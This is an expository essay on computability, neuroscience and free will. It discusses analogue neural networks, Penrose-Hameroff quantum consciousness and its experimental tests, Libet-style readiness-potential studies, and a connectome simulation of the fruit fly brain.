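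In 1994 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag described an example that sounds much more like a brain, an artificial neural network. Such a network consists of simple units that send each other numbers, and each connection multiplies the number it carries by a weight. Siegelmann and Sontag showed that if the weights are fractions, these networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can. If the weights can also be numbers whose endless digits follow no computable pattern, some networks can compute functions that no Turing machine can.

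The extra power comes from information in the weights, as it does when a coin has an uncomputable bias. Suppose a weight is a number between 0 and 1 whose nth binary digit is h(n). The network doubles the number. If the result is 1 or more, the first digit was 1 and the network subtracts 1; otherwise the first digit was 0. The network then doubles what is left to find the second digit, and so on. After n doublings it has the nth digit, which is the answer to the halting problem for machine n.

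Nobody could build this network on purpose without already knowing the answers to the halting problem. A weight that arose by chance would almost certainly be uncomputable too, but its digits would be no more useful for solving the problem than a record of coin tosses.

Noise causes a more general problem, because doubling the number also doubles any error in it. If the weight is wrong by one part in a thousand, ten doublings make the error about as large as the number itself, so the network can read only about ten digits reliably. An ordinary program could store those ten digits in a table. To read the hundredth digit, the network would need a weight accurate to about one part in 10³⁰, and the connections between nerve cells are far less precise than that.

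In 1998 the computer scientists Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that this problem affects a broad class of analogue systems, those with a fixed number of units whose activity stays within limits and is subject to some noise at every step. Such a system cannot reliably distinguish two internal states that differ by less than the noise. If noise blurs the activity of each unit by about a hundredth of its range, for example, one unit has only about 100 distinguishable states, and two units have about 10,000. The total is finite for any fixed number of units. Maass and Orponen concluded that the system can reliably do only what a machine with finitely many states and no tape could do, so noise makes the network less powerful than a Turing machine.

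Müller cites Siegelmann's work as good reason to believe that analogue mechanisms could compute functions that no Turing machine can. Mechanisms with unlimited precision could do this, but everything at body temperature is subject to noise. Maass and Orponen's theorem about noise covers only reliable answers, and a brain does not have to be reliable. But if noise often changes the answer, the brain gains only randomness, and a Turing machine can calculate the probabilities unless they are themselves uncomputable.

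### Why quantum effects would not be enough

A Turing machine can simulate quantum mechanics, so quantum effects in the brain would not make the brain more powerful than a Turing machine, though people sometimes suggest they might. A quantum system of n parts, each with two possible states, needs up to 2ⁿ numbers to describe it. Standard quantum theory gives a rule for calculating how these numbers change and the probability of each measurement result. A Turing machine can follow this rule to any required precision.

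Simulating a quantum system on an ordinary computer this way would be hopelessly slow. For a system of 300 parts, the computer would have to track about 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But Borsten and Kim note that quantum computers can compute exactly the same functions as Turing machines, although they can probably compute some of them much faster. If a brain were a quantum computer, it might be much harder to simulate than biologists now suppose, but it would still be computable.

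Penrose thought Gödel's theorem showed that human understanding is not computational. He accepted that known physics does not go beyond computation in the way this view required, so he looked for a non-computable process in undiscovered physics. He and the American anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff developed a theory of where in the brain such a process might act.

### Orchestrated objective reduction

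Quantum theory allows a particle to be in a superposition, a combination of two states such as being here and being there. When somebody measures its position, they find it in only one place. Physicists call this change the reduction or collapse of the quantum state, and disagree about what, if anything, causes it. Penrose proposed that gravity does, whether or not anyone measures the particle.

He and Hameroff call their theory orchestrated objective reduction. It concerns microtubules, which are hollow tubes inside cells that help to keep the cell in shape and to move materials around it. They consist of a protein called tubulin. The summary in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) and Penrose's formula for the collapse time give the following sequence:

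1. **Input.** Ordinary signals enter the brain and affect the microtubules. This step is computable.
2. **Superposition.** Tubulin molecules enter superpositions of two different shapes. Their states become linked across many neurons, so that they form one large quantum state. This is computable.
3. **Development.** The quantum state changes according to the standard rule of quantum theory. This is computable, although very slow to simulate.
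4. **Threshold.** The two shapes put the tubulin's mass in slightly different places, which would curve space-time in two different ways. Penrose thinks this makes the superposition unstable, so that it collapses after a time of about τ = ħ/E. Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E is the gravitational energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. This is computable.
5. **Collapse.** Each tubulin molecule ends up in one shape or the other. Penrose supposes that the choice between the possible results is not computable. This is the only step at which the brain would exceed a Turing machine.
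6. **Experience and action.** The theory identifies the collapse with a moment of conscious experience. The new shapes then influence how the neurons behave.

A larger mass or a greater difference between the two arrangements makes E larger, so the superposition collapses sooner. A collapse after 25 milliseconds, for example, requires an E of about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules. Hameroff and Penrose estimated that reaching this E would require about 20 billion tubulin molecules.

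The formula is computable, and it predicts when the superposition will collapse but not what it will collapse into. *Time-Irreversible Quantum-Classical Dynamics of Molecular Models in the Brain* (2025) describes the collapse in the theory as probabilistic, which would differ from Penrose's claim that it involves something uncomputable. If the results were random and had the usual quantum probabilities, a Turing machine could calculate those probabilities, and the brain would be no less computable than radioactive decay. Penrose adds an uncomputable element because of his argument from Gödel's theorem. If that argument fails, so does the main reason for thinking that step 5 goes beyond computation, even if gravity does collapse quantum states.

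Recording the results of many collapses could hardly show whether collapse follows an uncomputable law, because for any finite list of results, some Turing machine could print that list. Scientists might still accept an uncomputable law if it belonged to a theory that explained many other things. So far, Penrose has not stated such a law.

The theory also has a problem with volition. *Quantum information theoretic approach to the hard problem of consciousness* (2025) objects that consciousness in this theory is a product of the collapse and does not cause it. If so, a woman's conscious experience of deciding to sign a letter would come from a process that the experience did not direct. Hameroff and Penrose could reply that the experience and the collapse are the same event, so the experience causes whatever the collapse causes. That would let her experience affect whether she picks up the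 pen, but it would not let her decide how the collapse turns out.

### How long a superposition could last

A superposition in the brain would have to last until gravity collapsed it. Stray molecules, ions and radiation interact with the superposed particles and quickly destroy the effects that distinguish a superposition from an ordinary state. This process, called decoherence, is the main obstacle to building quantum computers. Engineers usually limit it by isolating the computers or cooling them to very low temperatures, but the brain is warm and wet.

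In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated how quickly decoherence would happen in a brain. He considered a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing, which would put about a million sodium ions in two places at once, and a microtubule in a superposition of two electrical states. He calculated that the superpositions would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds, with the microtubule's lasting longest. Events such as the firing of a neuron take from a thousandth to a tenth of a second, so even the longest of Tegmark's times is ten billion times too short for a superposition to last through the fastest of these events.

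Hameroff and the physicists Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszynski replied that Tegmark had calculated the lifetime of a superposition that their theory does not use. He had assumed electric charges 24 nanometres apart, while in their theory the two positions of a tubulin molecule's mass differ by about the width of an atomic nucleus. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) notes that they also accounted for shielding and the electrical properties of the surrounding material. Their revised estimates of the lifetime were between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. They suggested that gel and ordered water around the microtubules might extend this to between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ seconds.

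Their complaint about the separation is reasonable, since a critic should test the superposition that the theory describes. But without the extra shielding, which they assume living neurons have, even their longest time is 250 times too short for a collapse after 25 milliseconds. Both sides calculated these times from models, and nobody has observed the large superposition that the theory needs.

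### Experiments with microtubules and anaesthetics

Defenders of the theory hope to find evidence in how anaesthetics work. Anaesthetic gases remove consciousness while leaving many other brain functions intact, and the stronger ones tend to dissolve better in oil. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* suggests that these gases act in oily pockets inside tubulin, where they would disturb its quantum behaviour.

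*Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports measurements of how far energy travels between certain light-absorbing parts of tubulin in a solution of microtubules. The distance was 6.6 nanometres without an anaesthetic, 5.6 with etomidate and 5.8 with isoflurane, a reduction of 12 to 15%. This shows that these anaesthetics affect microtubules in a test tube. But the theory needs a quantum state that extends across many neurons, and even without an anaesthetic the energy travelled less than the length of one tubulin unit, which is about 8 nanometres.

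Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, reasoned that if isoflurane causes unconsciousness partly by binding to microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules might interfere with it. They put eight male rats in a chamber with 4% isoflurane and measured how long each took to lose its righting reflex. A rat had lost the reflex when it could not turn over from its back and get all four paws on the floor within 30 seconds. They tested the rats in several sessions before injecting them with epothilone B and in several more afterwards. The people timing the rats did not know when the injections contained the drug.

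After the drug, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex (95% confidence interval: 37 to 109 seconds), and seven of the eight took longer than before.

Every session with the drug came after every session without it, which weakens the experiment. Rats may become more tolerant of isoflurane with repeated exposure, so they might have taken longer in the later sessions anyway. Khan and colleagues checked this with four other rats that never received the drug. Over a longer series of sessions, those rats also came to take 69 seconds longer.

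Khan and colleagues argue that tolerance could not explain their main result. The eight rats showed no increase before the drug, and the researchers' most cautious estimate was that tolerance might account for 40 of the 69 seconds. But when they left out eight unusual measurements, the confidence interval for the whole increase fell to between 13 and 43 seconds, mostly below the 40 seconds they allowed for tolerance. Injecting half the rats with the drug and half with a harmless solution, over the same series of sessions, would have been a much better test.

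Other studies give the result some support. *Quantum theories of consciousness* reports that later work with other drugs that act on microtubules broadly replicated and extended it. *Conscious active inference II*, from the laboratory that did the rat experiment, cites a confirming study in mice and another where an anaesthetic immobilised tadpoles by acting on their microtubules. Evidence from people is weaker. Khan and colleagues describe a study in which surgery patients who had received chemotherapy that stabilises microtubules needed more painkillers than other patients, but not significantly more anaesthetic.

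Even if microtubules help to explain anaesthesia, they may do so without a large quantum superposition. Neurons use microtubules to carry materials and to change their connections, so a drug that alters microtubules could, through ordinary chemistry, change how a rat responds to isoflurane. *Quantum theories of consciousness* proposes a more specific test, in which researchers would measure quantum signals in microtubules while varying the type and dose of anaesthetic. The theory predicts that stronger anaesthetics will weaken the signals more. So far, only a computer model has shown this pattern. Finding it in the laboratory would support step 2 of the theory, but not the uncomputable choice in step 5.

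### Looking for gravitational collapse underground

Other physicists have tested the idea that gravity collapses quantum states. The physicist Lajos Diósi arrived at the same formula as Penrose for how long a superposition lasts, but he also proposed a law for how the collapse happens. In his version, random noise keeps giving every particle tiny pushes. Charged particles emit radiation when pushed, so matter should emit very faint X-rays and gamma rays.

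Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for this radiation at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where rock blocks nearly all cosmic rays. They ran a germanium detector inside a copper and lead shield for about 62 days. It recorded 576 events in the energy range they studied, and they expected 506 from ordinary radioactivity. The difference was too small to count as evidence of gravitational collapse.

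The amount of radiation that Diósi's law predicts depends on R₀, the length over which one spreads out each particle's mass. Treating particles as exact points would make E infinite and the collapse instantaneous. Penrose suggested using the actual spread of an atomic nucleus's position, which for the germanium in the detector is about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres. The experiment showed that R₀ must be at least 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, about eleven times as large. The predicted radiation is proportional to 1/R₀³, so with Penrose's value the detector should have recorded about 140,000 extra events.

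Later experiments have raised the limit. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) report in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* that XENONnT, a liquid-xenon detector built to look for dark matter, has now raised it to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres.

Curceanu and colleagues, several of whom worked on the Gran Sasso experiment, say that these experiments have not refuted Penrose. The experiments excluded the combination of Diósi's law with Penrose's choice of R₀. Diósi's law remains possible with a large enough R₀, and so might a version in which the noise has fewer high frequencies and so produces less radiation. Penrose has never proposed a law for how collapse happens, and his formula alone predicts no radiation, so the experiments did not test his formula.

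*Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy* (2025) describes a kind of gravitational collapse without such noise. Testing it would require putting far heavier objects, with masses approaching about a fiftieth of a milligram, into superpositions and watching directly for collapse. Nobody can do this yet. Penrose's idea is therefore still possible, but these tests have not ruled it out largely because it is too incomplete to make the prediction they checked.

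### Conway and Kochen's free will theorem

In 2006 the mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen published the free will theorem. According to the theorem, if experimenters have a certain kind of free will, then so do elementary particles. People sometimes cite it as a proof from physics that determinism is false, but it does not deal with the brain or computability.

The theorem makes three assumptions about physics:

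- **Spin.** An experimenter can measure the square of a certain particle's spin in three perpendicular directions. The results are always two 1s and a 0, in some order.
- **Twins.** Physicists can prepare two such particles so that measuring both in the same direction always gives the same result, however far apart they are.
- **No instant influence.** What an experimenter chooses to do with one particle cannot affect a distant particle faster than light could travel between them.

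Suppose Alice and Bob are far apart and each has one of the twin particles. Alice chooses three perpendicular directions to measure, and Bob chooses one. Suppose also that the past had already fixed the result of every measurement they could choose. Bob's particle must then have a definite result for each direction, and this result cannot depend on which directions Alice chooses. If Bob's direction is one of Alice's three, the two results for that direction must match. So Alice's particle must have the same list of results, and every set of three perpendicular directions on the list must have two 1s and a 0.

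But no such list exists, because Kochen and the mathematician Ernst Specker had proved in 1967 that one cannot assign 0s and 1s to every direction in this way. A particular set of 33 directions is enough to produce a contradiction. So the past had not fixed how the particles would respond.

The argument also assumes that the past does not determine which directions Alice and Bob choose. If it did, the particles would need predetermined results only for the directions that Alice and Bob were going to choose, and there would be no contradiction. Because the theorem assumes that the experimenters' choices are undetermined, it cannot show that people have free will or that determinism is false. A determinist can accept the mathematics and reject this assumption, but she would then have to believe that the past coordinated the particles with the experimenters' choices, which many physicists find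 very hard to accept.

Conway and Kochen use "free will" to mean only that the past does not determine a choice. A particle does not deliberate or have reasons for giving a 1, so its freedom is much less than what people usually mean by volition. Alice and Bob could also use the decays of a lump of radium to set the directions. If those decays were undetermined, the theorem would apply just as well, so it doesn't distinguish people from machines.

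### A machine with an oracle

If Penrose is right that something in the brain does what no Turing machine can do, the version of the parity argument that relies on computability would fail. A brain would then differ in principle from an ordinary computer, though the difference might have nothing to do with volition.

In the late 1930s Turing described a machine that could consult an "oracle", a black box that answers questions no Turing machine can answer in every case, such as whether a given Turing machine halts. He did not suggest that anyone could build an oracle.

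Suppose an engineer gives a robot an oracle that can tell whether any Turing machine ever halts. The robot reads the reference number at the top of a letter and uses the oracle to check whether the Turing machine with that number halts. If it does, the robot signs the letter. If not, it puts down the pen. No ordinary computer could predict what the robot would do with every possible letter. Yet the robot is completely deterministic, because its rule, the reference number and the oracle's answer determine what it does. The content of the letter makes no difference. If a computer has no will because it only follows its program, then this robot has no will either.

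The robot would still be bound by its rule if the engineer built the oracle into its circuits instead of putting it in a separate box. This would make the robot more comparable to a person as Penrose describes one, because he thinks the uncomputable process is part of a person's own understanding. A woman whose brain contained an oracle might see mathematical truths that no computer could establish, and this might help her make better decisions, but it would not explain why a decision was hers or how she could have decided differently.

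The oracle would not make the robot unpredictable in principle either, because another machine with the same oracle could predict what it would do with any letter. Machines with this oracle have their own halting problem, which none of them can solve, for the same reason that no Turing machine can solve the original one. A more powerful oracle could solve that problem, and a still more powerful one could solve the next, but all of these machines would still strictly follow their rules.

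Penrose might say that the collapse in step 5 is not deterministic. Several results would then be possible, and the luck objection would apply to whichever one occurred. If scientists found out how microtubules did something uncomputable, engineers might learn to make a device that did the same, perhaps out of tubulin. People who think a computer only follows its program would probably say that such a device only follows the laws of physics.

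## What experiments and simulations of nervous systems show

A deterministic nervous system should do the same thing whenever it is in the same state and receives the same input. Nobody can put a whole brain into the same state twice, but physiologists can come fairly close with a single neuron.

### Giving a neuron the same input twice

In 1995 the neuroscientists Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski injected an electric current into neurons in slices of rat cortex, repeated the same current many times, and recorded when the neurons fired. With a constant current, the timing of a neuron's spikes (the brief electrical pulses that neurons use to signal) soon varied from trial to trial. With a current that fluctuated, as a neuron's natural input does, the spikes came at the same times on every trial to within a millisecond.

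The likely reason is that a constant current keeps the neuron's voltage close to the firing threshold for a long time, so a tiny disturbance can advance or delay a spike. A sudden rise in current carries the voltage past the threshold too quickly for small disturbances to matter. The mechanism that produces spikes therefore seems nearly deterministic under natural conditions. But Mainen and Sejnowski injected the current directly, bypassing the synapses.

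Synapses are much less reliable. In 1994 Christina Allen and Charles Stevens studied single synapses in slices of hippocampus and found that more than half of the arriving impulses produced no response in the next neuron. They ruled out some other explanations, such as impulses failing to reach the synapse, and concluded that the release of the chemical transmitter is probabilistic.

Ion channels, the proteins that let charged atoms through a neuron's membrane, also add noise. Recordings from single channels show the current switching on and off at irregular times even when the voltage is steady. Much of this noise averages out across many channels. If a patch of membrane has 10,000 channels that are each open half the time, the number open typically varies by about 1%. With 100 channels it varies by about 10%, so the noise matters most in the thinnest fibres.

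None of this shows that neurons involve true chance. An ion channel opens when heat jostles it into a new shape, and someone who knew the position and speed of every nearby molecule might have predicted when. Physiologists use "noise" to mean variation they can't trace to anything they controlled or measured. Quantum mechanics may make some of the jostling truly random, but their recordings would look the same either way.

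Simple deterministic rules can produce a record that looks random. One such rule takes a number x between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4x(1 − x), and repeats. Suppose an observer records "left" when the number is below a half and "right" otherwise. Starting from 0.3, the numbers are 0.3, 0.84, 0.5376, 0.9943 and 0.0225, so the record begins left, right, right, right, left. For almost every starting number, each pattern of lefts and rights turns up as often as it would in tosses of a fair coin. Someone could therefore detect the fixed rule from the numbers but not from the lefts and rights alone.

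Any error in the starting number also doubles, on average, at each step. Someone who knew the rule perfectly but the starting number only to one part in a million would be guessing after about 20 steps.

### Turns in a featureless drum

The behavior of whole animals also varies when their surroundings stay constant. In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* (2007), Maye, Hsieh and colleagues glued fruit flies to small hooks and measured the twisting force each fly produced as it tried to turn in flight. Thirteen of the flies flew for half an hour inside an evenly lit, featureless white drum. They kept making sudden attempts to turn, at irregular intervals.

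Maye and colleagues asked whether random noise could explain the timing, and compared the flies with increasingly elaborate random processes:

- **A constant chance of turning at each moment.** The flies had too many long intervals between turns for this.
- **A chance that itself varies at random.** This gave a similar mixture of long and short intervals, but the order was wrong. Shuffling a fly's intervals destroyed some of their structure, which suggests that when a fly turns depends partly on when it turned before.
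- **A cascade of random processes, each driving the next.** This could produce some dependence on the past, but less than the flies showed.

They then used part of each record to forecast the rest. Nonlinear models, which can represent small differences growing into large ones, forecast it better than linear models. Maye and colleagues concluded that the turns came mainly from a few unstable processes in the fly's brain, with some noise added. They credited flies with "genuine spontaneity", but stressed that the processes behind it may well be deterministic. The rule 4x(1 − x) shows how behaviour could be both spontaneous and deterministic.

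The experiment is good evidence that a fly's behaviour is more than a set of responses to stimuli, but it does not show that a fly in exactly the same state could have turned the other way. Instability makes that question harder to answer because an unstable process magnifies small disturbances, whatever their cause. If an ion channel opened truly at random, the effect might grow until it changed a turn, but the turn would look the same if some unmeasured molecule had caused the channel to open.

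Instability doesn't distinguish flies from machines either. Maye and colleagues tried to imitate the flies with a simulated agent made of three linked generators, one to start a turn and two to steer. They could adjust it to turn much as a fly does or to show the same signs of instability, but not both at once. This failure counts against their agent but not against computer programs in general.

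Behaviour can also stop looking spontaneous when researchers measure more of what the animal senses. Censi, Straw and colleagues (2013), in *Discriminating External and Internal Causes for Heading Changes in Freely Flying Drosophila*, reconstructed what flies could see as they flew freely. A single number calculated from this view explained 93% of the flies' turning decisions. The flies in the white drum had no such view to react to, so this result does not explain their turns.

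In *Collective action or individual choice*, Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues (2021) used a maze in which about 70% of flies walked into the bright arm and 30% into the dark one. The biologist Seymour Benzer had noticed in similar experiments that if he separated the flies that ran to the light from those that did not and tested them again, the same percentage of each group ran. This shows only that no permanent feature of a fly determines what it does every time. *Predictable or Not?*, which quotes Benzer, suggests that each fly might have some freedom, because if genes and environment determined its choice, it should choose the same way again. But the first run changes the fly's state, so its next choice could differ even if both were determined. Steymans and colleagues concluded that individual character and spontaneity both contribute to the flies' choices.

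### Two readings of the same biology

Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist at Trinity College Dublin, thinks noise helps make organisms free. In his 2023 book *Free Agents*, he argues that molecular noise prevents the state of a nervous system's smallest parts from completely determining what the animal does next. Animals have evolved ways to suppress the noise when they need precision, for example by pooling the signals of many neurons. They can also exploit it when they need to escape a predator or try something new. On Mitchell's account, noise helps produce options, and the animal then selects among them based on its goals and what it has learned.

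Sapolsky draws the opposite conclusion from the biology in *Determined*, also from 2023. He traces an act back from the neurons that fired a second earlier to that morning's hormones, and then to the person's adolescence, life in the womb, genes and culture. He finds no point in this history where a neuron did something that earlier events had not caused. Like other critics of libertarianism, he argues that random events in the brain would not give a person any more control.

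Sapolsky and Mitchell disagree about whether the noise in neurons is truly random, which recordings from neurons cannot settle. The evidence doesn't support Sapolsky if he means that the past fixes every release of transmitter, or Mitchell if he means that it doesn't. But Sapolsky's main conclusion, that nobody deserves blame, doesn't depend on whether the noise is random.

They also disagree about whether an act can be free because it expresses the animal's own goals, when earlier events shaped those goals. This is the old dispute between compatibilists and their critics, and noise adds little to it. Some programs already generate options at random and keep the best one. If Mitchell is right that animals choose and such programs don't, the difference must be that the animal's goals are its own.

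### Brain activity before a decision

Researchers also investigate whether earlier events fix a choice by trying to predict it from brain activity. In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage at the scalp that begins a second or more before a person moves of her own accord. It is so faint that researchers usually have to average recordings from many movements to see it.

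In 1983 the American physiologist Benjamin Libet compared the timing of the readiness potential with people's awareness of deciding. He asked them to flex a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it, while they watched a spot circle a clock face about once every two and a half seconds. After each movement they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. On average, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, and the urge came about 200 milliseconds before it. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* gives the gap between the readiness potential and the urge as about 350 milliseconds, while *Decoding time from space*, a review of research with such clocks, gives it as about 300 milliseconds or more.

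Libet concluded that the brain begins a voluntary act before the person is aware of intending it. He did not conclude that people lack free will, because he thought a person could still consciously veto the movement.

The delay applies to a narrow part of the decision. *The performance of mind* points out that Libet's participants had already consciously agreed to move a finger. Their awareness of exactly when they would do it seems to have come late.

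Libet's method also could not show which of two things a person would do. *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) tested whether a brain scanner could. Participants watched letters that changed every half a second. When they felt the urge, they pressed a button with their left or right index finger, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. They took about 22 seconds on average to press a button, and usually reported having decided within the second before pressing it.

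The researchers trained a program to recognise patterns of brain activity that preceded left and right presses, then tested whether it could predict other presses. It did better than guessing when it used signals from the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, recorded 7 seconds before the reported decision. Soon and colleagues put the real lead at up to 10 seconds, because the scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind neural activity. But the accuracy for these early signals was below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. John-Dylan Haynes, who led the study, said in comments published by Medical Xpress (2008) that the study did not finally rule out free will, because nobody yet knew whether a person could reverse a decision that these brain regions had prepared.

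Recordings from inside the brain give better predictions over shorter times. In 2011 the neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried and his colleagues recorded from 1,019 neurons in twelve patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients moved a finger whenever they liked and reported when they had decided to. Many neurons gradually changed their firing rate over the 1.5 seconds before the reported decision. The researchers used this activity to predict when patients would move, not what they would choose. From 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements, they could tell with more than 80% accuracy that a decision was coming, 700 milliseconds before the patient reported making it.

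Brain activity can predict some actions in mice as well as in people. Mitelut, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* that activity across the cortex predicts some of a mouse's actions several seconds ahead.

### Noise that crosses a threshold

Libet took the start of the readiness potential to be the moment when the brain begins to act. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that nothing in particular happens at that moment. In their model, a quantity x, which stands for activity in the brain's motor system, changes over each short interval dt by

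dx = (I − kx) dt + noise.

Here I is a weak, steady push towards moving, which comes from having agreed to do the task, and k is a leak that pulls the activity, x, back down. Without noise, x would settle at I/k, a little below the threshold for a movement. Noise makes x fluctuate, and the person moves when x happens to cross the threshold.

The slow build-up then comes from how researchers select their data. If a river's level wanders at random and floods a road whenever it rises above two metres, the average level over the hours before each flood will climb smoothly to two metres. The start of that climb does not show that a flood was already on its way, because the level often rises just as far at other times and then falls without reaching the road. Researchers select data in the same way when they average recordings from the seconds before each movement.

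Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's experiment and chose the model's settings to match how long people waited before moving. With the same settings, the model also reproduced the shape of the readiness potential, accounting for 96% of its variation. This is a better test of the model than fitting the settings to that shape directly.

They then tested a new prediction. In 150 further trials, participants sometimes heard an unpredictable click and had to press the button at once. If activity wanders all the time, it should sometimes be near the threshold when the click comes, and those responses should be the quickest. The fastest third of responses followed a stronger negative voltage than the slowest third, and the difference was already present in the half-second before the click. Because the click was unpredictable, participants could not have been preparing for it.

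On this account, the brain commits to moving only about 150 milliseconds before the button press, roughly when people say they felt the urge, so Libet's gap largely disappears. Schurger and colleagues said they had shown only that the readiness potential could reflect spontaneous fluctuations, not that it does.

Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, points out that real neural noise fluctuates slowly, whereas modellers had usually assumed that it was independent from one moment to the next. He therefore examined how the model behaves with slowly fluctuating noise.

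*Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) compared people choosing when to skip a long wait with people skipping it on instruction. Before self-timed actions, brain recordings from different trials became more alike. This suggests a consistent process of preparation, which a model with steady noise would not obviously predict. However, the noise itself might shrink before people act.

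Researchers have also interrupted people to ask whether they are preparing to move, so that participants don't have to remember a clock time. Some found a readiness potential before the interruption only when the answer was yes, suggesting that it might reflect a conscious intention. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, suspected that some of those participants had been too close to moving to stop. They told 24 students to cancel any movement when they heard a tone, and analysed the 20 who showed a clear readiness potential. They grouped separately the trials in which a student still pressed the button within 200 milliseconds of the tone.

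The build-up before the tone appeared only in those failed attempts to stop. When students managed to stop, it was absent whether or not they said they had been preparing. When Gavenas and colleagues put the failures back among the "yes" answers, the earlier result reappeared. The early readiness potential therefore does not seem to mark the beginning of a conscious intention. Gavenas and colleagues also acknowledge that there are competing models to Schurger's. One of them, in which activity rises linearly at a rate that varies from trial to trial, can also reproduce the waiting times and the shape of the readiness potential.

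In all these experiments people act for no particular reason, which is an odd way to study free will. In 2019 Uri Maoz and his colleagues had people choose between charities. In some trials the choice affected which charity would get money, and in others it made no difference. The usual readiness potential came before the arbitrary choices but was largely absent before those that mattered. When someone has no reason to move now rather than a second later, neural noise may well determine when she moves. We can learn little from that about how she would make a decision she has reasons for, such as whether to sign a letter.

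### What a prediction says about determinism

A prediction that is right 60% of the time is compatible with both determinism and chance. If a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, someone who always bets on heads will be right 60% of the time, even if each toss is random. A weather forecaster with one old barometer might also be right 60% of the time, even if the weather were completely deterministic. The early signals that Soon and colleagues found could reflect a slight bias like the coin's, for example towards the left button, that a later event can easily overturn.

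The leaning may not be an unconscious decision either. People who try to choose at random tend to switch between options too often, so someone who knew only a participant's last few presses might also predict the next one better than chance. Soon and colleagues checked that their signals did not carry over from one trial to the next, but their result still shows only that something in the brain is related to the coming choice, not that the brain has already made it.

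If researchers could record a person's brain in enough detail to predict nearly every button press ten seconds ahead, this would be strong evidence that her earlier brain state had settled, or nearly settled, those choices. Failure would be weaker evidence for chance, since accuracy could level off because of something the researchers were not measuring. Predictions of the rule 4x(1 − x) would also fail if the starting data were slightly inaccurate, though the rule is deterministic.

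In Schurger's model, noise is responsible for when people move, but this does not establish indeterminism. Simulations usually generate this noise with a deterministic formula, so a simulated participant can show a realistic readiness potential and waiting times even though every step follows a fixed rule.

Even a perfect prediction of a choice would not show that the choice was unfree. We can predict that an honest judge will refuse a bribe, for example, but that does not show that the refusal is unfree. An early brain signal would threaten a person's control over a movement only if it would have produced the same movement whatever the person thought about making it.

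### A fruit fly's brain in a computer

A model that simulates behaviour, rather than only predicting it, has to carry out the steps that lead to it. Simulations of small brains have improved quickly. In 2019, *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* described a model with 20,089 neurons and about a million synapses, which its builders ran in a resting state. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues simulated more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. They took the wiring from a connectome, a map of the connections researchers had traced in electron microscope images of a fly's central brain.

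Each simulated neuron follows the same rule. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts. When a neuron that connects to it fires, its voltage moves up or down depending on which chemical the other neuron is likely to release, and the size of the change depends on how many synapses join the two. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. Otherwise, the voltage leaks back towards rest. Shiu and colleagues took almost every number in the model from earlier measurements or the connectome. They were free to adjust only one, the strength per synapse.

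The model leaves out a great deal:

- It ignores the shapes of neurons and differences between their receptors.
- It has no gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between neurons, and no neurons that signal without spikes.
- It has no long-range chemical signals and no internal states such as hunger.
- Its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, whereas many real neurons fire all the time.

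Nothing in its equations changes the connections either, so the model cannot learn.

Shiu and colleagues tested the model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. In the model, stimulating the neurons that taste sugar activated a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. Stimulating them on one side of the fly had a stronger effect on the motor neuron on the opposite side, which fits the way real flies bend the proboscis towards food. The response depended on the wiring. The motor neuron responded in all 100 simulations when the connection strengths were correct, but in only one of 100 when the researchers shuffled them.

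In a larger test, the researchers used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis. They then checked the predictions in flies genetically modified so that light could switch on each type. The model picked out 11 types, and 10 of them caused the movement. Of the 95 that it predicted would do nothing, four also caused it. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. That figure overstates its success, because most of the types have no effect on the proboscis, and predicting no movement every time would have been right for 92 types, or 87%. But that approach would have found none of the 14 types that cause the movement, while the model found 10.

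Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% agreed with experiments. When they excluded the test of 106 types, 84% of the rest agreed.

Some of these successes were surprising. Biologists had thought that one group of taste neurons attracted flies to food, but the model predicted that it would suppress feeding. In real flies, switching on these neurons stopped many from extending the proboscis to weak sugar, but not to strong sugar, as the model also predicted. For grooming, the model correctly predicted that a group of touch-sensitive neurons would barely activate a neuron involved in cleaning the antennae, despite having 78 synapses directly onto it.

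The errors tended to involve neurons that inhibit others or release slow chemical signals. In a model where every neuron starts silent, inhibiting one has no effect because there is no activity to suppress.

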